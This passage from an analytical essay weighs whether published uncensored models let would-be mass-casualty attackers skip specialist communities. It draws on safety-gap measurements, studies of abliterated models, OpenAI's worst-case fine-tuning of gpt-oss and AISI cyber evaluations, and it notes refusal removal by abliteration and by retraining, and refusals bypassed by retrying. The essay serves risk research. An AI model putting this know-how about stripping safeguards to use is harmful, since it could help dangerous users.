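A producer can also claim that if he stopped, somebody else would publish an equally good model. Under the best-shot rule this is often true, and it is a fair reply to anyone who blames him alone for what a user does. But the producers together still make a difference, because if they all stopped, the person in the middle band would face the 90. Bengio and colleagues make a related point about open-weight releases, that each may add an acceptable amount of risk while together they add a large amount.

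We can use the same numbers to work out when hobbyists take the place of a specialist community. Without hobbyists, four people from the middle band could share all the work, including removing the refusals once. Dividing 110 by four gives 27.5 each, and adding 20 each for finding and trusting one another gives 47.5, well below the benefit of 100. They would have had good reason to form a community, but a published model lets each of them act alone for 25. If the figure for finding and trusting one another were above 72.5 instead of 20, which seems plausible for would-be mass murderers, the community would never have formed. The hobbyists would then have made possible some attempts that nobody would otherwise have made, which is worse than sparing a few people the need to meet.

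### The precedent of security tools

Security researchers have argued for years about a similar free ride on their own work. Offensive security tools are software that imitates an attacker so that an organisation can find its weaknesses before a real attacker does, and many researchers publish theirs for free. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) describes both sides of the argument. Critics say that publication gives adversaries free capabilities and wastes a chance to make them pay for development, which in the terms used here is the difference between *d* and *a*. Supporters say that the tools educate defenders, keep professional testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed field. Litvak, then at the Israeli company Intezer, wrote that very little evidence existed for either view.

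He set out to measure how often attackers reuse the tools. According to Virus Bulletin's *The OST map*, the abstract of his conference talk, Intezer's team compiled leading open-source tools with many different settings to generate the code patterns they could leave, then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that the team checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports. Attackers most often adopted code for hiding inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely.

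Litvak found that groups at every level of skill reused public tools. The least capable groups pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to delete text that gave them away. A middle tier, mostly cybercriminals, understood the tools well enough to customise them. The most sophisticated groups, often with state backing, built the tools into their own or used them sparingly. Litvak told The Daily Swig that criminal groups have a particular reason to use public tools, because they have less money than governments.

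Other evidence suggests that attackers commonly use tools made for security testing, and that they have continued to do so. *Cobalt Strike & Metasploit Tools Were Attacker Favorites in 2020* (Sheridan, 2021) reports that the security company Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers used to control malware. Two security-testing tools, Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, accounted for 1,441 and 1,122 of them, together about a quarter. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported that a growing number of attackers, some with ties to Russian ransomware gangs, were using AdaptixC2, a free framework for penetration testing.

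People build tools for defence, and attackers who contributed nothing use them. It is harder to establish whether the tools cause attacks that wouldn't otherwise happen. Turla, a hacking group widely linked to the Russian state, used Metasploit for its first break-in because anyone can use Metasploit, so a failed attempt wouldn't reveal who was responsible. Turla could presumably have written its own tool, so it belongs in the expert band, but a count of reuse would include it alongside a petty criminal who could never have managed alone.

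Axios' *Open-source tools fire up supply chain attacks* (2024) comes closer to the middle band. It reports research on software supply chain attacks, in which hackers compromise one supplier's software to reach its customers. These attacks were once rare and complicated, and open-source code and legitimate hacking tools contributed to their spread. Both state groups and lower-level criminals got better at them. It is hard to claim more than a contribution, because criminals may also have been copying a method they had seen work.

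The comparison with uncensored models is weaker in other ways. Litvak was most doubtful about the benefits of publishing remote-control tools and attack frameworks, because they contain all the features an attacker needs for the next intrusion. For such tools, *r* may be very small. Removing refusals adds no such capability, and much of the remaining work in a biological attack is physical.

Defenders also benefit when attackers reuse public code. Litvak showed how to write rules that detect it, and Intezer used its mapping to find nearly undetected samples from Lazarus, another hacking group. A model running on an attacker's own computer usually leaves no comparable trace on the victim's. There is also much more evidence on security tools than there is likely to be on mass-casualty attacks, because cybercriminals attack constantly and leave behind millions of samples.

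Free tools haven't done away with criminal groups either. A ransomware gang is already something like a specialist community, and the gangs that adopted the free tool AdaptixC2 didn't disband. They still had to choose victims, negotiate ransoms and launder money.

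## What refusal removal gives a dangerous user

How much work an uncensored model saves a dangerous user depends on the model's knowledge as well as on how readily it answers. In 2025 a team at the research organisation FAR.AI proposed a measure that covers both. Its results are the best available evidence that general tools are enough, but it is easy to read too much into them.

### Knowledge multiplied by willingness

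Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model after refusal removal. Ideally they would have measured this capability with realistic high-risk requests and answers written by experts. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself help an attacker. So they measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the results:

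usable dangerous capability = *K* × *C*

Here *K* is the share of questions a model gets right on a knowledge test, and *C* is its compliance rate.

The knowledge test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The team counted whichever of the four options a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the test could measure the model's knowledge even when it would otherwise have refused.

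To measure the compliance rate, the team used one language model to write open-ended harmful requests and another to discard any it classified as safe. This left 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. An automated judge then labelled each response as compliance or refusal.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested ten models, five from Meta's Llama 3 family and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They removed refusals by abliteration and by retraining on 51 harmful examples. They also retrained models on 50 or 1,000 harmless examples, to imitate a customer who weakens the safeguards by accident.

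The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose with size, from about 55 per cent for the smallest to about 85 per cent for the largest. Removing refusals barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with the dangerous requests from typically under 5 per cent to up to 95 per cent. The team found similar patterns in chemistry, in computer security and in the Qwen family.

The table uses these figures to compare what refusal removal adds with what better knowledge would add. It takes the top and bottom of each range, plus an imaginary model that gets every question right.

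| | Accuracy, *K* | Compliance, *C* | *K* × *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, refusals intact | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Smallest model, refusals removed | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Largest model, refusals intact | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Largest model, refusals removed | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Perfect knowledge, refusals intact | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Perfect knowledge, refusals removed | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

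For the largest model, removing refusals raises the score from 0.04 to 0.81, and perfect knowledge would then add only another 0.14. Refusal removal provides most of the gain in either order. Teaching the model everything first would add only 0.01, because it would still refuse nearly every request, and removing its refusals would then add 0.90. If this measure captured everything that matters, a specialist community that spent years on domain-specific training could add only a small fraction of what hobbyists already give away.

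The table also shows why the safety gap widens as models grow. Larger models have more knowledge that refusals had blocked, though their refusals are no easier to remove. If accuracy stays the same when refusals are removed, the gap is *K* multiplied by the change in compliance, which is 0.90 here. That makes the gap 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest.

Someone who tested only the released versions would miss this, because those versions score close to zero at every size. Yet Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

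### Why the score flatters general tools

The table combines figures from different models. The 85 per cent accuracy is for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which the team retrained using a compressed copy but didn't abliterate, because it was too big for their hardware. The 95 per cent is the highest compliance rate among the altered models and may not be that model's own rate. The 5 per cent doesn't hold for every original model, because Llama 3.3 70B complied much more often than the rest of its family before anyone altered it. The 0.81 therefore illustrates what the measure implies, and no single model is known to have scored it.

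Guessing inflates the accuracy figures too. A model that guessed every answer would get a quarter of four-option questions right, and if it complied 95 per cent of the time it would score 0.24 for usable dangerous capability. A standard correction subtracts the 0.25 expected from guessing and divides by the remaining 0.75, which turns 0.55 into 0.40 and 0.85 into 0.80. The largest model's accuracy is then twice the smallest's, rather than about one and a half times. Perfect accuracy would add 0.19 to the largest model's score after refusal removal, instead of 0.14, but refusal removal still accounts for most of the total.

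A bigger problem is that answering multiple-choice questions is very different from giving someone usable help. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its models of that name, describes the kind of information in such tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" to help someone cause severe harm. A model that fails the test is probably not much use to an attacker, but passing doesn't show that a model would be useful, because choosing the right answer from four options is easier than producing it without them, as the model would have to do for someone with a practical problem.

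Errors also compound when a task has many steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model gets each step right with the same probability, that its errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. The chance that it gets the whole task right falls quickly:

| Chance of getting each step right | All of 10 steps | All of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

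Raising accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent, which looks like a small improvement on a test, triples the chance of getting through ten steps and multiplies the chance of getting through twenty by about nine. Under these assumptions, the last few points of accuracy could matter a great deal, even though they seemed to add almost nothing in the first table.

Real tasks can be easier or harder than this. Someone who knows the field will catch some of the errors, and a broken program often produces an error message that the model can use to try again, but a mistake in a laboratory may go unnoticed for weeks. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test doesn't measure reliability per step, so the second table can't show how good a particular model is. It does show that two models with similar test scores could differ widely in practical use, and that multiplying accuracy by compliance wouldn't reveal the difference.

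The measure also multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by the compliance rate on dangerous ones, which assumes that a model is equally competent on both. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is less competent on dangerous questions, their measure overestimates usable capability.

The score also doesn't measure uplift. The Combating Terrorism Center points out that "confident nonsense" gives a user no uplift. A correct answer counts in full towards the score even if the user could easily have found it elsewhere. The same problem arises when comparing one model with the next. In its own tests for weapons-related risk, Google found that Gemini 2.5 answered more accurately and in more detail than Gemini 2.0, but that users could already have got many of the same ideas from the older model.

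The unaltered model's low score may also be misleading. It measures how often the model complies with plain requests, but a dangerous user can reword a request, split it up or use a jailbreak. If he would have got some of the answers that way, the hobbyists have given him less than the full jump from 0.04 to 0.81 suggests. They have mostly given him convenience, which may matter a lot in a long project with hundreds of questions.

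### The altered models in circulation

Dombrowski and colleagues altered the models themselves, using graphics processors that few hobbyists own, but a free rider takes whatever altered models strangers have published. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 altered models from Hugging Face, chosen to cover the main families and sizes, and five unaltered ones for comparison. All were small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware.

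Sokhansanj gave each model 50 harmful prompts. On average, the unaltered models complied with 19.2 per cent of them and the altered models with 80.0 per cent. For requests classed as harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75 per cent. It rose least for requests for prejudiced material. Sokhansanj added a two-page notice to the article in January 2026, so the exact percentages are worth checking against it.

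Compliance didn't depend on size. One model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of several much larger ones. A heavily compressed copy ranked second, so compression evidently doesn't bring refusals back. The most compliant model was a blend of several others, and it complied more often than one of them. Models that had been both abliterated and trained further also complied often.

The comparison is rough, because most of the 20 altered models aren't versions of the five unaltered ones. One weakly safeguarded model from DeepSeek, which complied 39 per cent of the time, also raises the unaltered group's average considerably. None of the other four complied more than 18 per cent of the time.

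The 80 per cent is a generous count too, because it includes partial compliance. We also can't read it as the share of weapons questions that a downloaded model would answer. Many of the prompts are about fraud, discrimination, misinformation or political speech that Chinese regulations restrict, and a model that answers those might still refuse to discuss nerve agents.

Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to classify the responses, and its labels matched his own on 99.3 per cent of a sample of 300. The classifications are therefore probably sound, but they measure whether a model complied, not whether its answer was correct. He found that 2.6 per cent of the altered models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6 per cent were errors, and he concluded from these low rates that users need not give up capability to get compliance. That goes further than his evidence, because nonsense meant things like repeated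 words or meaningless symbols, and fluent instructions that don't work would have counted as full compliance.

In his download data, compressed copies made up 47.5 per cent of the repositories whose format he could identify, but only 10.1 per cent of the downloads. Most downloads were of models at or near full precision, commonly with about eight billion parameters. These figures rely on how producers labelled their files, but if they are roughly right, many users avoid the loss of quality that comes with compression. The models they get are still fairly small, and the FAR.AI results suggest that such models would know less than large ones.

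Newer models aren't consistently harder to alter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five newer models with their predecessors and found that some kept more of their refusals after removal, by up to 37 percentage points, while others kept about as many or fewer. If one model resists removal, a free rider can switch to another, as long as the alternatives are about as capable.

### What else changes when refusals go

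Retraining worsens a model's written answers, which multiple-choice scores don't measure. Dombrowski and colleagues had their models answer 100 harmless trivia questions in their own words and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the answers. The retrained models' answers were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', even though their accuracy on the knowledge test had hardly changed. The drop occurred with both harmless and harmful training examples and was smaller in larger models. Abliterated models answered about as well as the originals.

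The difference matters because a dangerous user wants explanations, and a model can get the right answer and still explain it badly. It also favours abliteration, the method Heretic automates. Abliteration is the cheapest and now the most common way of removing refusals, and it seems to do the least damage to the model.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports similar results. It responds to a legitimate complaint that models asked to work on case files may refuse or soften material about violent and sexual offences. Abliteration changed scores on three standard tests by at most one point and reduced needless refusals of safe prompts to zero. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5 to 55.5 per cent, so the altered model still didn't comply with nearly half of them. The TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, about twice the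 largest drop that Arditi and colleagues had found.

TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, and a model that has become worse at rejecting conspiracy theories hasn't necessarily become worse at chemistry. Still, two studies have found that scores fell only on the truthfulness test, and a user who can't check the model's answers depends on it to be truthful.

The researchers in the court study also read the summaries and found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence, while the abliterated model kept them. Compliance rates miss this difference because a model can comply with a request and still omit information it could have given. If that happens with dangerous requests too, refusal removal gives the user fuller answers as well as more of them, and the change in compliance understates the gain.

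Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes caused by abliteration in a task where refusal shouldn't matter. He had models play the research director of an investment fund. Each model read the same analysts' notes and debate, then predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the next week. He compared two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Qwen, with abliterated versions of them made by a single producer. Sixty shares, 18 weeks and five repetitions gave 5,400 decisions for each of the four models.

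Abliteration changed the models' decisions even though neither original had refused any. Abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both predicted rises more often in weeks when the market fell as well as in weeks when it rose. None of the models, abliterated or original, had any real skill at picking shares.

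Fafuła also asked each model to write a sentence against its own decision and to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Words expressing uncertainty became rarer in both abliterated models, falling from 3.68 to 2.73 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. Stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell slightly, by 0.008, in Gemma. The models followed instructions about as well as before, except that Gemma, when asked what would change its mind, named a concrete price or level 85 per cent of the time instead of 95.

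If technical answers changed in the same way, a dangerous user would be reading instructions from a model that expressed less doubt but was no more accurate, and that might overestimate his plan's chances. A novice relies on hedges to know which parts of an answer to check. In the earlier inequality, this change would raise *r*, the work that remains after he has the model, or lead him to underestimate *r* and fail.

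Share tips are limited evidence for that conclusion. Fafuła tested one role, in Polish, with models from one producer whose exact method isn't public. He made three main predictions before the experiment, and only the one about optimism held up under the test he had planned. He had also predicted that low-confidence answers would become rarer, but there were almost none to begin with, and he settled on his list of uncertainty words only after the run. The effects may well be real, but they may have no bearing on whether a model gets a chemical reaction right.

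Fafuła's experience with the files is more directly relevant to free riders. He had to discard one complete run because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template, which garbled the instructions before they reached the model. An earlier pilot had compared an original and an altered model that were compressed in different ways, and its main finding didn't hold in a cleaner comparison. He caught the outdated template by checking the exact input one word fragment at a time. Someone who had downloaded the model to use at home would probably have had a slightly worse model and never known why.

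### The base model does most of the work

These side effects are all small compared with the difference between a weak base model and a strong one. Refusal removal adds no knowledge, so dangerous users who rely on other people's tools are still limited by the capabilities of the models that companies choose to release. Those models have been improving quickly, at least at cyberattacks.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, some within reach of a technically minded beginner and others requiring an expert. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as closed models released in February.

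The seven-month figure comes from longer exercises, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI regards these exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what an attacker has to do. The longer lag also fits with errors compounding, since a model that is nearly as good on single tasks can fall well behind over many steps.

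This method can measure the lag only for closed models that open models have already matched. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

In July, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The results give some idea of how far open models still trailed the strongest American ones. The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for cyberattacks a month earlier, and with the strongest American models, which the testers ran with system-level safeguards switched off.

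| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article also reports that the cyber capability of both American and Chinese models has risen since early 2025, with the Chinese models behind throughout.

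Kimi K3 completed a full simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Moonshot later released the model's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

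A person who had been using GLM-5.2 could switch to Kimi K3, which gets six steps further on average in the simulated attack, without having contributed anything to either model. He only has to wait for better models, and the wait is getting shorter. Attempts are also getting cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. The main obstacle left is hardware, but he can rent machines or use a hosted service such as Abliteration.ai.

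A dangerous user may not need the hobbyists. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network during the joint tests. AISI found much the same with other open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. A model that is already willing has almost no safety gap, however dangerous it is. If *K* is 0.85 and *C* is 0.95 before anyone modifies the model, removing its remaining refusals adds almost nothing. A small safety gap can therefore mean that a model knows little, that its safeguards are hard to remove, or that it had few safeguards to begin with. For attacks on computer systems, the third explanation seems to fit some of the strongest open models, whose users benefit from the developer's work rather than the hobbyists'.

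None of this automatically applies to biological or chemical weapons. AISI cautions that its results concern only cyber capabilities and should not be used to infer anything about others. Developers have reason to let a model write exploits, since security testers need the same skill, but less reason to let it help with a pathogen. The FAR.AI results suggest that refusals in biology do withhold knowledge the models have, but those models were released in 2024. Newer open models' multiple-choice scores would have little room left to rise even if the models' practical usefulness were still increasing rapidly.

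## What a specialist community would add

A specialist community would be worth joining only if it offered members something that a downloaded model doesn't. Its six jobs would be making models willing to comply, adding knowledge of the field, checking whether the answers work, packaging models so that members can use them, teaching newcomers, and keeping everyone motivated. Other people already do some of these jobs for their own reasons.

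| Job | Do general tools already do it? | What specialists might still add |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model willing | Yes, almost completely | Very little |
| Knowledge of the field | Mostly, through the base model | Domain-specific training |
| Checking the answers | Often for code, hardly at all for laboratory work | Experts and experiments |
| Packaging | Yes, for running a model and chatting with it | Products that carry out a whole task |
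| Teaching newcomers | In part | Demonstration and correction by a person |
| Encouragement | Hardly | Company and approval |

### What groups do for their members

Cybercriminals are the easiest group to study because they have had communities for decades and write a great deal in them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts, covering over 15 years, to see how criminals were adopting generative AI. Much of what these communities offer is commercial or social rather than technical.

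Early hacking tools were hard to use, so some people made money by helping buyers set them up. Sellers then found they could earn more by renting out access with the help included, and most cybercrime now relies on ready-made code, templates and services. Nobody had to build a similar trade for language models, because redistributors and programs such as Ollama had already made them easy for everyone to run.

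A specialist group could go further and package a whole crime as a product that would let one person do what now takes a gang. Hughes and colleagues call this a "Stand-Alone Complex". They imagine it as an extreme case, and they found little evidence that AI has so far disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Even if somebody built one, its users would be customers who had to pay for it but didn't have to join a community.

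Teaching is harder to replace. Newcomers to the forums value the social ties and shared identity as much as the knowledge, so Hughes and colleagues think others have overstated the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors. They also found that low-skilled criminals get less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts. The tools mostly benefit people who can already program, and who use them to check for errors or look up things they have forgotten.

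This may not carry over to mass-casualty attacks. People join hacking scenes partly for company, which someone planning to kill a large number of strangers may not want. He also has no ready-made scripts to use, so a model that explains things could help him more than it helps a novice hacker.

General tools are worst at providing encouragement. A model that agrees with everything its user writes might provide a little, though this is speculation. But an attacker can get encouragement and models from different people. An extremist group that knows nothing about language models can still provide grievance and approval, and a member can download a model from hobbyists who have never heard of the group.

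Hobbyists' tests also leave a large gap because they don't show whether a technical answer is right. The gap matters less for code, which a user can run, than for laboratory procedures. A group that included an expert could catch some mistakes in those procedures by reading them, but the expert would be just as useful to a group without a model.

### OpenAI plays the specialist

OpenAI once did what a specialist community would do, which provides a direct test of what field knowledge adds. Before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company wanted to know how dangerous a capable adversary could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made one version of the larger gpt-oss model that simply no longer refused, much like a hobbyist's, and others that they also trained to be as capable as possible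 in biology or hacking. The difference between these versions roughly measures what specialists add once a model no longer refuses.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an adversary with strong technical expertise, the equipment for advanced training, the ability to gather material on the hazardous field, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own most effective training methods, which no outside group has. The cybercrime underground is far less capable. Hughes and colleagues describe it as lacking the research money, skills and equipment to develop new technology, and new kinds of attack usually reach it from academics, security companies and governments.

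OpenAI easily removed the model's refusals by training it further. The altered model refused almost none of the unsafe prompts and kept its score on a test of graduate-level science, much the same result as hobbyists get with abliteration.

The biology results are more mixed. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20 per cent on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. The version trained in biology scored higher than the experts. It also did well on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people in a field rarely write down.

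The model did worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which is close to the skill that a novice with a failed experiment needs most. On one such test it scored below 54 per cent, the score that puts an expert ahead of four-fifths of other experts, even though OpenAI had seen the weakness early and directed some of the training at it.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025 whose refusals they had removed for the purpose. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, the two scored about the same on average. The biology version also scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, then one of the strongest open models, when both could search the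 web.

While discussing the hacking results, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing, so the part of the work that needed biologists seems to have contributed the least. Hobbyists already remove refusals, and plenty of ordinary software lets a model search the web. OpenAI did train its model to browse better than it had before, so some of that gain took skill, though not in biology.

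More biology training data might not have helped much either. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data, cutting several biology datasets by about half. The closed model o4-mini, which has similar general ability, had no such cut. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that an adversary couldn't get a quick gain by restoring the missing data, although elsewhere in the paper they list restoring it as something that might still raise scores.

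The specialist training barely improved the model's hacking. The team tested the models on competition puzzles, which involve breaking into a program or decoding a file, and on five simulated networks that require a series of connected steps. The released gpt-oss had never refused any of these tasks, so training could not make it more willing to do them. Training it on easier puzzles raised its score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss throughout. The team tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

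The model's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools, and giving up on promising approaches too early. These weaknesses affect any long task on a computer, and a group of expert hackers would have no special advantage in correcting them. Developers work on them constantly because they want models that can do office work and write software.

Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that about 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle would let the model solve three-quarters of them. A group with money could afford that many attempts when using its own machines to search published code for weaknesses. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably give the attacker away.

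### How much the result can bear

The study suggests that in 2025 a specialist community would have added little to what an uncensored model could do in hacking, and only a modest amount in biology. OpenAI judged the extra risk to be small, and it had a stake in the answer because the findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. But it published results that could support other conclusions, and the study's errors don't all bias the result in the same direction.

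Some limitations of the evidence make specialists look weaker than they are. Wallace and colleagues say that their training material was fairly small and incomplete, and that their tools were simple. They were also a single team preparing a release, whereas a community could keep working for years. Small gains on a test can also matter a lot in a long task, where one wrong step spoils the rest.

Other features of the study make specialists look stronger. People who want to carry out a massacre are unlikely to have OpenAI's staff and equipment. The comparison with rival open models also favours gpt-oss, because the team gave those models no special training.

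If the best training available couldn't bring a model up to expert level at protocol debugging, a community would have gained little from sharing specially trained models. But the same result shows that human experts were still better than the model at this task, so a biological weapons group that included an expert could have offered its members something that no download did.

It is harder to judge the models of 2026 from a 2025 model. In one respect, specialist training looks even less worthwhile now, because a free rider can wait. If open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months in 2025, as AISI estimates for cyberattacks, a free model as good as o3 would have appeared between October 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI's specialist version of gpt-oss hadn't caught up with o3 by August, so a group that had spent millions to get that far would have been perhaps two to six months ahead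 of people who did nothing.

Kimi K3's results in simulated network attacks in July 2026 suggest that general progress has corrected weaknesses that the specialists couldn't. Those exercises differ from the ones OpenAI used, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a score of zero now understates what open models can do.

Training may also achieve more on a stronger model. A few points of extra accuracy don't help someone whose model fails at the first long task, but they might be decisive once the model can finish one. We can't tell from OpenAI's result whether this has happened. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may eventually reach the level that OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology before gpt-oss came out.

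Domain-specific training can also come from people with no hazardous purpose. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous skill could be a by-product of training a model for ordinary science or computer security. Biologists have begun to build models that make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences and protocols. If they publish such models openly, a dangerous user could free-ride on a specialist community of respectable scientists, as he does on the hobbyists. The specialists would have added something important, but he still wouldn't need a community of his own.

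### From answers to laboratory work

OpenAI tested models on their own, but a community exists to help people. Three studies from 2026 compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. They found that models helped people a lot in answering questions and inconsistently in writing plans, while any benefit in the laboratory was hard to detect.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biological experience computer-based problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The researchers had expert scores for four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with models outscored the experts on three of those four. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question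 and no help from models or colleagues.

The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. Novices failed to get good answers that the models could have given, or got them and chose something else. Somebody who knew how to use a model well could have taught them to do better, and hobbyist forums are full of such advice. But recognising which answer is right takes some knowledge of the field.

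Of the participants, 89.6 per cent also reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary closed models of 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For problems like these, even the hobbyists' contribution may have been smaller than it appears.

Planning an attack takes more than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which people with a little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some model-assisted plans contained instructions rated equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public sources only in the radiological field. Amazon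 ran the study before releasing the model and used the results to decide on safeguards, so the results don't describe the model that customers received.

Laboratory work is the hardest test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks.

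| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, rate the researchers planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, rate that experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual rate | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Those actual rates come from four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Nearly everyone failed, and the group with models did no better than the group without them.

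With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. After seeing the results, they combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that models reduce a novice's chances, and the high end that they more than double them.

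The same method gives a multiplier of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. That would raise the share of novices who finish from the 6.6 per cent seen without models to about 9 per cent, or about 16 per cent at the top of the range. Even then, more than four in five would fail, though a rise of that size would matter a lot if the aim were an epidemic.

The secondary results show signs of a real benefit. People with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than people without them, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In the cloning task, they requested their first materials earlier but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and reagents. A novice has no good way to recognize these errors. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of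 any single model, presumably because it can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

The participants' models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Switching off classifiers does not remove a model's own refusals, so the models may still have declined some requests. Since the materials were harmless, refusals probably caused few of the failures. The trial therefore gives a fair idea of how much a model that didn't refuse could have helped a novice in mid-2025. The participants' models were also better than those a free rider could have downloaded then.

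The study supports the view that much of the barrier lies outside the model. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so participants didn't have to buy anything suspicious or set anything up. The tasks were separate, and some were simpler than the real thing. About 19 in 20 participants still failed, and a person working in secret would also face the difficulties that these arrangements removed.

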